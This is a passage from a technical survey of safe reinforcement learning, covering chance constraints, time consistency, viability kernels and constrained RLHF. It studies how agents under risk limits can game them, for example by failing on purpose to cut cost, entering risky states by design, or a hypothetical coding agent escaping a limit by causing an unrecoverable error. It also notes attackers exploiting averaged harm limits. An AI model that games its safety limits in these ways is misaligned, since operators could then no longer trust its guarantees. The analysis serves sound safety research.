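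The experiment used a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and steers around a rectangular obstacle. The limit on the probability of collision was 10%. Neural networks approximated the expected costs, and the exact theory does not cover this approximation. From one starting point, the resulting controller hit the obstacle in 4.5% of 200 runs. A controller that replanned at every step, using 25 random samples of the disturbances, hit it in 17% of runs and had a higher average cost (672 against 528). The comparison is somewhat unfair to the replanning controller because it had a ten-second limit for each decision and often ran out of time near the obstacle.

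The measured risk was within the limit for 168 of the 185 other starting points, between 10% and 20% for 11, and between 20% and 71% for six. Cordiano and colleagues suggest that approximation errors and limited training data may have caused the risk to exceed the limit.

### Humanoid robots and drones

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) want the limit to hold during training as well as afterwards. Under the multiplier method, the coding agent carries on after every error in its first rounds, because the penalty for failure starts at zero. On a real robot, those rounds could cause damage.

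At each update, their method finds the policy change that would most improve performance, then makes the closest change that satisfies a safety condition. It uses this condition instead of a penalty for violations. The condition allows a large change when the current policy is well within the limit, and pushes the policy back when it is over.

The method estimates the risk from trial runs, so it can make mistakes. Suppose that the first policy meets the limit and the estimates at any one update are badly wrong with probability at most β. Then, with probability at least 1 − Kβ, every policy in the first K updates satisfies

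P(failure | μ, π) ≤ δ + c

Here c is a margin that depends on the bias of the estimates and shrinks as the number of trial runs grows. For 1,000 updates and β = 0.00001, the guarantee holds with 99% confidence. If the first policy is unsafe, the updates shrink the excess risk towards c instead. The proof assumes that the risk changes smoothly with the policy, that the updates are small, and that a change satisfying the safety condition always exists. The guarantee covers runs of fixed length and averages over the initial states.

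The robots did not train on the joint chance constraint itself, because a charge that depends only on whether the whole run was safe tended to stall learning. Mestres and colleagues instead charged about 1 for each unsafe step and gave a small credit for each safe one. Without discounting, keeping the expected total at or below zero guarantees the joint constraint, by Boole's inequality. With discounting, the bound on the risk of failure rises from δ to

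δ · (1 − γⁿ) / (n(1 − γ)γⁿ⁻¹)

for a run of n steps. The humanoid's runs lasted ten seconds, or 500 steps, with δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. The formula then gives about 3, which is no limit at all on a probability. The reason is that a violation at the last step has less than 1% of the weight of one at the first.

The evidence for safety therefore comes from the experiments. In simulation, a Unitree G1 humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl within set limits. It had to keep its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground while squatting, and its base and head below 0.2 metres while crawling (the limit was 0.3 metres at first). A small Crazyflie drone learned to fly between targets while staying at least 0.1 metres from moving obstacles. Training took 520 to 790 million simulated steps per task.

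The new method broke the limits less often than PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and earned similar rewards. On the squatting task, it was also safer than a multiplier-based version of PPO. However, PPO did about as well on that task when the designers added a well-chosen penalty for unsafe behaviour. The new method's main advantage was that the designers didn't have to search for the right penalty. The policies ran on the real robots without further training, and the drone avoided two approaching obstacles.

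Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't meet some conditions of the theory, including the required number of trial runs and the limit on update size. They also have no tight bound on the bias of their estimates, so the margin c is unknown in practice.

### Training language models from human feedback

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score well. A variant called Safe RLHF, introduced in 2023, collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. It maximises the helpfulness score subject to a limit on the average harm score:

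E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0

The average is over prompts x from a fixed distribution and responses y from the model. C is the score from a *cost model* trained on the judgements of harm. This is a single-step constrained Markov decision process in which the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action.

Safe RLHF offers no assurance that the trained model meets its harm limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds one by splitting the prompts into two sets. The algorithm trains a candidate model on the first set with the multiplier method, adding a safety margin to the estimated harm. It then tests the candidate on the second set and calculates an upper confidence bound on its average harm score. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

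The probability that this procedure returns a model whose true average is over the limit is at most δ, which is set to 0.1. The method doesn't directly limit the probability of a harmful response.

In 30 trials with a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, the procedure never returned a model that broke the limit. A procedure that failed exactly 10% of the time would succeed in all 30 trials about 4% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence for the stated confidence level. In tests on Llama3.2-3B with five progressively stricter limits, the procedure met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, although each setting was run only once.

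The guarantee assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. It also treats the cost model's scores as the correct measure of harm, so a harmful response that the cost model scores as harmless doesn't count against the limit.

Even if both assumptions hold, a constraint on the average doesn't protect individual prompts. Harmless responses have negative scores, which can offset the positive scores of harmful ones. Suppose 1% of prompts always lead to a response with a harm score of 50, and all other responses score −1. The average is 0.01 × 50 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.49, which satisfies the constraint. An attacker who discovers one of those prompts can get a harmful response every time. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that protection against such attacks needs guarantees for each prompt.

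Some newer methods don't rely on the average. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the whole distribution of harm scores with that of a reference model, so that many good responses can't offset a few very harmful ones. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives each input x its own risk budget ε(x), which limits the probability of a violation among the outputs the system accepts. This guarantee holds from each starting state, like the one Cordiano and colleagues prove for their vehicle.

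A context from later in a conversation, such as one where a coding agent has just overwritten the wrong file, may be so rare among the training prompts that it barely affects the average. If it is missing altogether, the guarantee doesn't cover it.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) models RLHF as a decision process with many steps, and shows that, with high probability, every policy run during training meets the safety limits. This extends the guarantee to more policies, but the limit is still on the expected cost of a whole run and doesn't apply again from each turn. For text generated one token at a time, *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) proves that requiring a minimum expected safety score at every step is stricter than requiring it only for the completed text.

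## How a policy can meet a limit at the start and break it later

A plan is *time-consistent* if it is still the best permitted plan in every state it leads to. In a Markov decision process with no safety limit, the best policy has this property. This is *Bellman's principle of optimality*, and most planning and learning algorithms rely on it because it lets them work backwards from the end of a task, one step at a time. A limit measured from the start can break the principle. An agent that reconsiders halfway through may find that its plan now exceeds the limit, or that it is stricter than the limit requires.

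### A limit that tightens

*On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) shows this with a problem that has only one decision. The agent starts in state x. With probability 0.5 it moves to a part of the system it can never leave, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it moves to state y and chooses between two actions. Action a earns $10 per step. Action b earns $20 per step, but the agent then spends 10% of its time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

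For an agent that starts in y, b is clearly better, since it pays twice as much and 0.1 is within the limit. For an agent that starts in x and plans to choose b, the expected share is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15

which is too high. The only policy that meets the limit from x therefore chooses a. If the agent replans when it reaches y, it switches to b and breaks the limit that it started with.

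Chong and colleagues work out what the original limit implies at y. If f is the share of bad states after y, then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × f must be at most 0.125, so f can be at most 0.05. They call the 0.075 drop in the limit the part "spent" on the way from x to y. But nothing bad has happened to an agent in y. The limit is lower because of the bad states on the other branch, which the agent can no longer enter.

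### A limit that disappears

Chong and colleagues show the opposite effect in their lottery problem. A person wants to be broke, on average, at most 30% of the time before retiring. If the person loses the lottery, they will be broke 40% of the time if they buy a yacht and 20% of the time if they don't. If they win, they can save the money or squander it.

If the chance of winning is ε and the loser doesn't buy the yacht, the limit on how often the winner may be broke is

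0.2 + 0.1/ε

This is 0.4 for a one-in-two chance of winning and 10.2 for a one-in-a-hundred chance. Nobody can be broke more than 100% of the time, so in the second case the winner effectively has no limit. By this formula, the limit stops having any effect once the chance of winning falls to 1 in 8, whereas the paper gives 1 in 11.

### Into the rocky tunnel

In *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Ho, Becker and colleagues found the same fault in problems where the agent cannot see the full state. Their example is a rover in a cave. Driving over rocks damages its wheels, which counts as a cost of 10, and the expected cost of the trip must not exceed 5. Tunnel A has a 50% chance of being rocky, and the rover's sensor is right 80% of the time.

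In a simplified version, the rover first chooses either a detour, which has a reward of 10 and a cost of 5, or a closer look at the tunnels. The closer look is equally likely to indicate rocks or clear ground. After a rocky reading, the chance of rocks in tunnel A is 0.8 and the expected cost of entering it is 8. After a clear reading, the expected cost is 2. If the rover takes the closer look and then enters A regardless of the reading, it has an expected cost of 5 and a reward of 12.

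Both plans meet the limit, so the best plan is to enter A every time. In half the runs, the rover enters A after learning that the expected cost is 8, even though another route would still keep it within the limit of 5. Ho and colleagues call this *stochastic self-destruction*. The agent deliberately exceeds a limit that it could have met, and chance determines the runs in which it does so. They attribute this behavior to how the limit is defined, so a better solver would not remove it.

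Replanning prevents the violation in this example. At the start, the low cost after a clear reading offsets the high cost after a rocky one. Once the rover gets a rocky reading, the clear reading is no longer possible, so its low cost can't offset the high one. If the rover then replans with the same limit of 5, it chooses the other route.

But replanning loses much of the reward. In simulation, a planner that made a new plan at every step earned 6.12 on average, when the detour would have earned 10. It skipped the detour because its first plan had an expected reward of 12, but earning that much required entering the tunnel after a rocky reading. When it got a rocky reading, its new plan was to stay out of the tunnel.

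### Giving up on purpose

Under a joint chance constraint, an agent can save money by failing. Schmid and colleagues illustrate this with a one-step task. One action costs nothing and always fails, and the other costs 1 and succeeds half the time. The agent must succeed with probability at least 25%.

If the agent always tries, it succeeds 50% of the time at a cost of 1. The lowest-cost policy within the limit tosses a coin and tries only on heads, so it succeeds 25% of the time at an average cost of 0.5. If the coin lands tails, failure is already certain before the agent has done anything.

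Coin tosses of this kind are a general feature of the problem. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) proves that an optimal policy can pick one of two fixed policies at random before the first step and follow it to the end. The limit applies to the average risk of the two policies, so the risk of one may be far above the limit.

The 2026 paper simulated a delivery robot with imprecise steering on four obstacle courses. The robot had to have at least a 60% chance of reaching its target within 15 steps without hitting anything, while moving as little as possible. Under the standard formulation, the robot stayed near the start in many of the failed runs. The table shows the average movement cost of failed and successful runs, alongside the results of a new formulation that counts only the cost of successful runs.

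| Course | Failed, standard | Failed, new | Successful, standard | Successful, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 6.85 | 16.38 | 16.23 |
| Simple with a slit | 0.68 | 6.75 | 16.23 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 6.83 | 13.30 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 4.10 | 9.21 | 7.04 |

The new formulation is based on the idea that saving fuel doesn't matter if the aircraft crashes. But if the method simply ignored failed runs, the agent could lower its average cost by crashing whenever a run's cost became high. The method therefore gives each run a weight between 0 and 1, which applies both to its cost and to its contribution to the required 60%. Failed runs and successful runs above a certain cost all have a weight of zero, so the agent gains nothing by making a high-cost run fail.

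In the one-step task, tossing a coin is as good as always trying under this rule. A second calculation then picks the safest of the best policies, which succeeds 50% of the time.

The cost of successful runs fell by between 1% and 24%, but the kind of failure also changed. Under the new formulation, failures mostly came from risky manoeuvres close to obstacles. A robot that stays near the start delivers nothing, but it doesn't hit anything. The experiment counted both as failures, so a designer who worries mainly about collisions should count missed deliveries separately from collisions.

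The new formulation still measures risk from the start. It removes one reason to fail on purpose, but it sets no limit in an unlikely state such as E, where the coding agent has just overwritten the wrong file.

### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

One remedy is to treat the limit as a budget and include what is left of it in the state. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, do this for costs that build up over a run. The budget z starts at d. After each step with safety cost l, it becomes

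z ← (z − l)/γ

where γ is the discount factor for safety costs. If z falls below zero, the agent pays a large penalty at every step from then on. In theory the penalty is infinite, so if any policy has a finite expected cost, the best one stays within budget with probability one. Bellman's principle holds again, because the best action depends only on the ordinary state and z.

The method changes the environment, not the learning algorithm, so Sootla and colleagues could combine it with several standard algorithms. On a pendulum swing-up task, every test run of three such combinations stayed within budget, while some runs of methods that limited the average cost went over. On a double pendulum, the average-cost methods learned to be careful from some starting positions but not others.

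The agent can also work with budgets it didn't train on. Policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well with budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, though a few runs went over budget. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 kept the agent within budget more reliably.

The method does have costs:

- Some combinations earned less reward than their average-cost counterparts.
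- Each limit adds a variable to the state, which can slow learning.
- The penalty has to be finite in practice, and in a harder navigation task a few runs still exceeded the budget.
- The agent can break the limit while it is learning.

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) addresses the last problem by adjusting the initial budget during training, which can reduce the number of violations. It also argues that the extra variable helps when the limit applies only to an average.

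A budget like this suits wear, fuel or small amounts of damage, but it is less useful for a single catastrophe. If a failure uses 1 unit of the budget and the budget is below 1, the agent must avoid failure with certainty. The coding agent can't do that, because its repairs sometimes fail.

A risk budget can be above zero, but the agent must then divide it among the possible next states. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, let the agent choose any division whose combined risk is within the current budget. For an expected cost, the combined risk is the probability-weighted average of the budgets, so unlikely states can receive very large ones. Chow and Pavone prove that dividing the budget this way restores Bellman's principle and gives the same optimal value as the original problem.

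This means that it also keeps the original problem's bad behaviour. Chow and Pavone test the method on a lottery with a 10% chance of winning and a limit of 0.3 on the risk of bankruptcy. Squandering the prize leads to bankruptcy for certain, while saving it carries a risk of 0.05. A loser who saves has a risk of 0.2. The paper reports that the best plan is to save in both cases, with an expected satisfaction of 12. But a budget of 1 for the winner and 0.2 for the loser also fits:

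0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

With that division, the winner squanders the money, and expected satisfaction is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. The agent is time-consistent because it always intended to squander a prize and still has the budget to do so. To protect the winner, the designer has to stop the agent from moving budget between branches.

### A limit after every history

Ho and colleagues do this with *recursively constrained* problems. The limit again starts at the original value, and each step reduces it by the expected cost of the action taken:

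new limit = (old limit − cost of the step)/γ

The expected cost from each reachable history onwards must stay within the remaining limit, so a low cost in one branch can no longer offset a high cost in another. In the simplified cave problem, looking at the tunnels adds no cost, so the limit after a rocky reading is still 5 and the rover may not enter tunnel A. Its plan accounts for this from the start, so it takes the detour and earns 10. That is 2 less than the self-destructive plan earns, but well above the 6.12 from replanning.

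They prove that Bellman's principle holds once the state includes the remaining limit, if at least one policy meets all the limits. The best policy also never needs to choose actions at random. They compared a solver for these problems with a standard one that applies the limit only at the start, with and without replanning. In the table, a violation means that the expected cost already incurred in a run exceeded the limit. In the tiger problem, an agent incurs a cost to listen at two doors before opening one. In the rock-sampling problems, a rover decides which rocks to examine.

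| Problem | Limit at start: violations, reward | With replanning | Limit after every history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 51%, 12.00 | 0%, 6.12 | 0%, 10.00 |
| Tiger | 75%, −1.69 | 14%, −2.98 | 0%, −5.75 |
| Rock sampling, small | 51%, 10.43 | 78%, 1.68 | 0%, 6.52 |
| Rock sampling, medium | 41%, 11.98 | 18%, 9.64 | 0%, 11.77 |
| Rock sampling, large | 36%, 10.78 | 20%, 11.17 | 0%, 6.61 |
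| Three tunnels | 50%, 1.61 | 31%, 1.22 | 0%, 1.03 |

The stricter limits always reduce reward, but results on the larger problems probably overstate the reduction because the new solver searches more slowly. When Ho and colleagues raised the limit so high that it had no effect, the new solver still reached only 15.3 on the medium rock-sampling problem after 1,000 seconds, while the standard one reached 24.0.

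A limit that applies after every history can also be impossible to meet. The coding agent has caused no harm when it enters E, so a 1% limit is still 1% there, or slightly more with discounting, and no policy can meet it from E.

A policy can meet a safety limit in every state where that is possible and still break the limit overall. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) gives a small example in which the expected safety score must be at least 0.5. Half the runs reach a state where the score is 0 whatever the agent does. In the other half, the agent can choose a score of 1 with no reward or a score of 0.5 with a reward of 1. Choosing the score of 1 would meet the overall requirement. A planner that applies the requirement separately in each state chooses the score of 0.5, because it meets the requirement there and earns the reward, and the overall score is then only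 0.25.

In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) let the designer set a separate limit for each state on the expected cost from that state onwards, regardless of any cost already incurred. They show that a good policy may need to depend on how the agent reached a state. In their example, a run starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, and both lead to s₃. In s₃, the agent can do nothing or take an action with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The limit is 0 in s₁ and 1 in s₂ and s₃.

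An agent that considers only its current state must do nothing in s₃, because acting would break the limit for runs that began in s₁. An agent with memory can act in s₃ if the run began in s₂ and do nothing if it began in s₁, which raises its expected reward from 0 to γ/2.

Memory also makes the calculation easier. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy that uses no memory is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists. When the policy can use memory, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal one in polynomial time, if the designer accepts small violations of the limits. For each state, it computes the achievable combinations of future reward and cost. During a run, the agent stores one such combination as a target and updates it after each step, so it doesn't have to keep the whole history.

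Their example also shows that an agent can satisfy a limit in every reachable state and still be unable to replan safely. Suppose an agent arrives in s₃ from s₁, forgets its target and plans again. The limit in s₃ allows it to act, so it acts, and the run breaks the limit that applied in s₁. Designers who want both properties can store the target or, as Ho and colleagues do, set later limits so that meeting all of them guarantees that the earlier ones are also met.

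### A limit on every run

Haviv recommended *sample-path constraints*, which each run must satisfy with probability one. Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, had compared these with limits on the expected long-run average cost. The two kinds of constraint are equivalent for some classes of problem but lead to different policies in many others.

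A sample-path constraint stops the lottery winner from squandering the prize, because any run in which the winner is always broke violates the limit, however rare that run is. With Chow and Pavone's rewards, the constraint lowers expected satisfaction from 14 to 12. It can still allow luxuries. In another version of the problem, by Chong and colleagues, only lottery winners may buy a yacht, because they can afford one without going broke too often.

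In Haviv's problem, however, no policy meets the constraint, because half the runs end in the part of the system where the agent spends 20% of its time in bad states, and the limit is 12.5%. Ross and Varadarajan's *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991) covers systems like this one, with several parts that an agent can't leave. It proves that a simple policy comes as close as desired to the best reward, but only if some policy meets the constraint.

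Ho and colleagues consider worst-case limits too conservative when the agent is uncertain about its surroundings. If the sensor can always be wrong, a rover with a strict limit of 5 must stay out of any tunnel that might contain rocks, even after the sensor detects none.

### Consistent measures and fixed prices

Another possible remedy is to change how the agent measures risk. A *risk measure* turns an uncertain cost into a single number, and some measures lead to very odd plans. Chow and Pavone describe an agent with a limit on the variance of its total cost. The first step costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. If the second step always costs 10, the total is 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the limit is below 25, the agent chooses a cost of 20 in the second step whenever the first step cost 0. The total is then always 20 and the variance is zero, but half the time the agent has incurred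 10 more than it needed to.

A *time-consistent risk measure* rules out some of these reversals. If it will rate one plan less risky than another in every situation that may come next, and both plans incur the same losses until then, it must rate that plan less risky now. Analysts can build such a measure by working backwards from the last step, including the risk of later steps when they assess each earlier one. If an agent minimises such a measure and has no other constraints, Bellman's principle holds.

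Using a time-consistent measure as a limit is not enough. Expected cost is time-consistent, and using it as the limit leads the rover into the rocky tunnel. Time consistency is also weak evidence that a policy is safe. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) shows that, for any policy that no other policy uniformly beats, one can construct risk measures under which that policy is time-consistent.

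A designer can instead drop the limit and give failure a fixed penalty. Chong and colleagues show that the Bellman equation for a constrained problem, with a penalty on violations, holds in every state that the optimal policy reaches. The only problem is that the policy may not meet the limit when the agent starts from one of those states.

The two-hour repair is worthwhile for the coding agent whenever the penalty per disaster is above five hours, however rarely the agent enters E. With a penalty of 100 hours, the agent always repairs when it enters E. The multiplier method from the previous section would instead reduce the penalty to zero when errors are rare, because the agent can then carry on without repairing and still meet the 1% limit as measured from the start.

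A fixed penalty does not limit the risk, though. If the repair took 50 hours, the same agent would carry on despite the 50% chance of disaster.

### Whether a changing limit is a fault

Chong and colleagues partly defend limits that change along the way. They prove that the original policy is still optimal at each state it reaches if the limit there is the residual one. In Haviv's problem, action a is the best choice at y with a limit of 0.05. They argue that Bellman's principle requires the rest of the plan to be optimal in the new state, but not for a problem identical to the original one. Similarly, a traveller who has spent most of a holiday budget can reasonably plan the last day around what is left.

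The comparison works well for the budget in Sauté RL, which falls only when the agent incurs a cost, but less well for Haviv's agent, which has incurred none. Chong and colleagues accept this as a legitimate concern. They cite Alexander Shapiro's definition of time consistency, under which decisions should not depend on events that the agent already knows cannot happen.

Whether those other events matter depends partly on what the operator is trying to control. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of Haviv's agent and has promised that, on average, they will spend at most 12.5% of their time in bad states. About 500 copies will be in the bad branch, so the others have to compensate by spending less time in bad states. For a single agent, the other branch is only something that might have happened. The fleet argument therefore doesn't justify the rover's behaviour to someone who depends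 on that particular rover, and an operator who can't tolerate losing even one should not accept it.

Chong and colleagues ultimately prefer to apply constraints only to the consequences of decisions. At y, the agent can't control whether it enters the bad branch, so that branch shouldn't count against it. With the limit of 0.125 applied only to what follows each of its two actions, the agent chooses b whether it plans from x or from y. The plan is time-consistent and earns twice as much at y. However, the expected share of bad states from x is 0.15, so the plan no longer meets the original guarantee.

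This approach is also risky if the agent can affect which branch it enters. If the coding agent had no limit on getting into E, and in E were responsible only for harm it could still prevent, it could escape a strict limit by causing an error that nobody could repair. Its choices in N therefore need a limit that includes the harm that may follow an error, and its choices in E need one that accounts for the 10% risk it can't avoid.

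## Viability: the states from which safety can be maintained

No useful safety guarantee can cover a car that is already too close to an obstacle to stop, so the designer has to work out from which states a collision can still be avoided. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall that blocks the whole road, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s each second. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. If the wall is 30 m away, the car has not crashed yet, but it will hit the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s even if the driver brakes as hard as possible.

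At speed v, the car needs v²/10 metres to stop. It can therefore avoid a crash from any state in which its distance d from the wall is at least v²/10 (counting a stop right at the wall as safe). These states form the car's *viability kernel*. In general, the viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. Massiani and colleagues call it the largest safe set, because a deterministic system that leaves it fails within a finite time, whatever the controller does. If the limit on risk is zero, it is also the largest set R for which a designer can offer a guarantee from every state in R.

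### Viable sets and invariant sets

In his 1999 lecture notes *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin calls a set *viable* if, from every state in it, at least one possible path stays inside, and *invariant* if every possible path does. The car's kernel is viable, but it isn't invariant if the driver is free to accelerate towards the wall.

If the driver brakes fully whenever d falls to v²/10, the car never leaves the kernel, so control engineers call the kernel *forward invariant* under that policy. A set that some policy can make forward invariant is a *controlled invariant set*, and the kernel is the largest one outside the failure set. A largest one exists because any union of controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant. From any state in the union, the system can stay in a set that contains that state.

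Aubin's notes build on Nagumo's 1942 theorem that, for a system that moves continuously, a closed set is viable exactly when the velocity at each point on its edge points inwards or along the edge. The designer can therefore check a set by examining the velocities on its edge, without simulating long runs.

### Deleting the states that cannot be saved

When there are finitely many states, a simple procedure finds the kernel:

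K₀ = all states outside the failure set

Kₖ₊₁ = all states in Kₖ with at least one action that leads back into Kₖ

The procedure stops when a round deletes nothing. Each earlier round deletes at least one state, so it always finishes.

In a toy example, a car is between 0 and 5 squares from a wall and has a speed between 0 and 3. On each turn, the driver raises the speed by 1, lowers it by 1 or leaves it alone, and the car then moves toward the wall by a number of squares equal to its new speed. It fails if that number is greater than its distance from the wall.

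| Speed | Distances deleted in round 1 | Deleted in round 2 | Distances left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 1 | 2 | 3 to 5 |
| 2 | 0 | none | 1 to 5 |
| 0 or 1 | none | none | 0 to 5 |

Round 1 deletes the states from which the car crashes on the next turn. Round 2 deletes the state with a speed of 3 and two squares left. From there the car can survive one turn by slowing to 2, but it is then right at the wall with a speed of 2, a state that round 1 deleted. Round 3 deletes nothing, so 20 of the original 24 states remain.

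The set Kₖ contains the states from which the agent can stay safe for at least k more steps. If the designer stops after round 1, the set still includes a state from which the car will crash in two turns. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), a paper on fisheries management, shows that in general these intermediate sets approximate the kernel from above, while any viable set approximates it from below. Stopping early can therefore leave unsafe states in the set, while using a smaller viable set only excludes some safe ones.

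Most physical systems have infinitely many states, so engineers usually run the procedure on a grid. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) describes conditions under which the result approaches the true kernel as the grid becomes finer. Wang and Zhang (2026) prove in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the exact sets also shrink to the kernel in continuous problems. Their proof requires K₀ to be closed, the set of actions to be closed and bounded, and the transition probabilities to vary continuously with the state and action.

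### The smallest future margin

The kernel gives a yes-or-no answer for each state. A *safety value function* also measures how much room is left:

V(s) = max over π of min over t ≥ 0 of margin(sₜ)

A state's margin is its distance to the boundary of the failure set, counted as negative inside the set. A policy's score is the smallest margin over the whole run, and V is the highest score that any policy can achieve from a given starting state. The viability kernel is the set of states where V is at least zero.

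In the car example, suppose a painted line that the car can cross replaces the wall. Full braking then gives V = d − v²/10. At 20 m/s, V is 20 m when the line is 60 m away, because the car stops 20 m before the line. When the line is 30 m away, V is −10 m, because the car stops 10 m past it.

For a deterministic system, the function satisfies

V(s) = min(margin(s), max over a of V(next state))

This is the numerical counterpart of the deletion procedure, and is studied in the field of *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*. A single failure makes V negative, however well the rest of the run goes, whereas the usual value function in reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so many good steps can make up for a bad one. A safety filter can let the ordinary controller act while V is well above zero and switch to the policy that maximises V when V gets close to zero.

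### Certifying a smaller set

Designers often need only part of the kernel. A *control barrier function* h is positive inside a chosen set, zero on its edge and negative outside. At every point on the edge, some available action must keep h from falling. If the controller always picks such an action on the edge, the set is forward invariant.

For the car, take h = d − v²/8, which requires 50 m at 20 m/s instead of 40. If the driver slows the car by a m/s each second, h changes at the rate

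v(a/4 − 1)

This is zero or more whenever a is at least 4, and the brakes can provide 5. The designer has now certified the set by checking one inequality. The car also stays in the set if the brakes are weaker than expected, as long as they can still slow it by 4 m/s each second.

Some subsets of the viability kernel cannot serve as safe sets. For example, the driver can avoid a crash from every state in which the car is at least 50 m from the wall and moving at no more than 20 m/s. But a moving car that is exactly 50 m away leaves this set immediately, so the set has no barrier function. Massiani and colleagues warn that finding a valid barrier function can be as hard as designing an optimal controller.

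A certified set smaller than the kernel also leaves room to recover from mistakes. A car at 20 m/s that is 45 m from the wall is outside the certified set, but it can get back in by braking fully. In a deterministic system, a car outside the kernel can't return without failing first, because any state from which it could return safely is already in the kernel.

Safe sets also solve a problem with controllers that replan at every step. Suppose a planner rejects only plans that crash within the next second. When a car is 30 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, the planner still finds plans it can accept. One second later, even after full braking, the car is 12.5 m from the wall at 15 m/s and can no longer avoid hitting it.

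The usual remedy is to require each plan to end in a controlled invariant set. At the next step, the planner can reuse the rest of the old plan and add one action that keeps the system in that set, so it always has at least one valid plan, a property called *recursive feasibility*. La Rocca, Saveriano and Del Prete (2023) point out in *VBOC* that any sufficiently large controlled invariant set will do. The argument assumes the system moves as the planner predicts, so the planner needs an extra margin if disturbances can push the system off course.

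### Kernels that allow some risk

When outcomes are random, the strict kernel can be too small to be useful. Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, instead include every state from which some policy stays safe for a fixed number of steps with at least a chosen probability. Written in terms of risk, this set is

K(δ) = all s for which min over π of P(failure | s, π) ≤ δ

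They calculate it backwards from the last step, as Lu and Yi do for their certificate. In each safe state, they choose the action that gives the highest probability of staying safe.

In the repair-or-carry-on example, the coding agent does best by repairing. The lowest achievable risk for a single task is then:

| State | Lowest risk | In K(0.1) | In K(0.01) | In K(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (normal) | 0.001 | yes | yes | no |
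| E (after an error) | 0.1 | yes | no | no |

No unfinished state is safe with certainty. The kernel of unfinished states is {N, E} at a tolerance of 0.1 and {N} at a tolerance of 0.01.

At a limit of 0.01, an agent that starts in the kernel and follows the safest policy can still leave by chance, since it enters E in 1% of tasks. This can't happen with a forward invariant set. Meeting the limit throughout K(0.01) therefore doesn't guarantee meeting it from every reachable state, because E is reachable and the risk there is 10%.

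Ville's inequality limits the probability that an agent starting well inside the kernel ever leaves it. From N, where the risk is 0.001, the probability of ever reaching a state with a risk of 0.01 or more is at most 0.1. From a state with a risk of 0.01, the bound is 1, so an agent at the edge of a probabilistic kernel may be almost certain to leave it.

The kernel also depends on the number of tasks. If the agent always repairs and then moves on to the next task, N stays in the kernel for up to 10 tasks at a tolerance of 0.01 and up to 105 tasks at 0.1. E drops out of the kernel at 0.1 as soon as one more task follows. If the tasks never end, failure is certain, so the kernel is empty at any tolerance below 1.

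Doyen and De Lara illustrate the build-up of risk with a point that must stay on −1, 0 or 1. At each step, the controller moves the point one place left or right. A random shock then moves it one place left with probability 0.01, or one place right with the same probability. From −1 or 1, the controller can move the point to 0, where the shock cannot push it out. From 0, the controller has to move it to −1 or 1, where a shock in the same direction pushes it out.

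Starting from 0, the best policy under these rules has about an 82% probability of keeping the point inside for 40 steps. (The paper gives 67%, but its formula for the middle position doesn't match the rules it states.) The probability keeps falling by about 0.5% per step and approaches zero.

*Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (2019) explains that a set in which the system can stay forever with a required probability always contains a smaller set in which a controller can keep the system despite every possible disturbance. There is no such smaller set in the three positions, or in a system where random noise can be arbitrarily large and can push the system out of any safe region. For that reason, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) makes claims only about a fixed number of steps.

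### Learning to stay in the kernel

The methods described so far need a model of how the system behaves. Learning algorithms can work without one or build their own, but their guarantees then depend on further assumptions.

One simple approach is to penalize the agent for failing and train it with a standard algorithm. Massiani and colleagues prove that there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy is safe from every state in the kernel and achieves as much reward as any safe policy can. The proof assumes deterministic transitions, bounded rewards and an upper limit on how long the agent can delay failure after leaving the kernel.

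Lengthening that delay greatly increases the penalty required, because discounting gives later failures less weight. In one example, a robot loses reward while it drives along a shelf and gains reward while it falls off. With the paper's settings, the penalty has to exceed 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time, and about 295 if it takes five.

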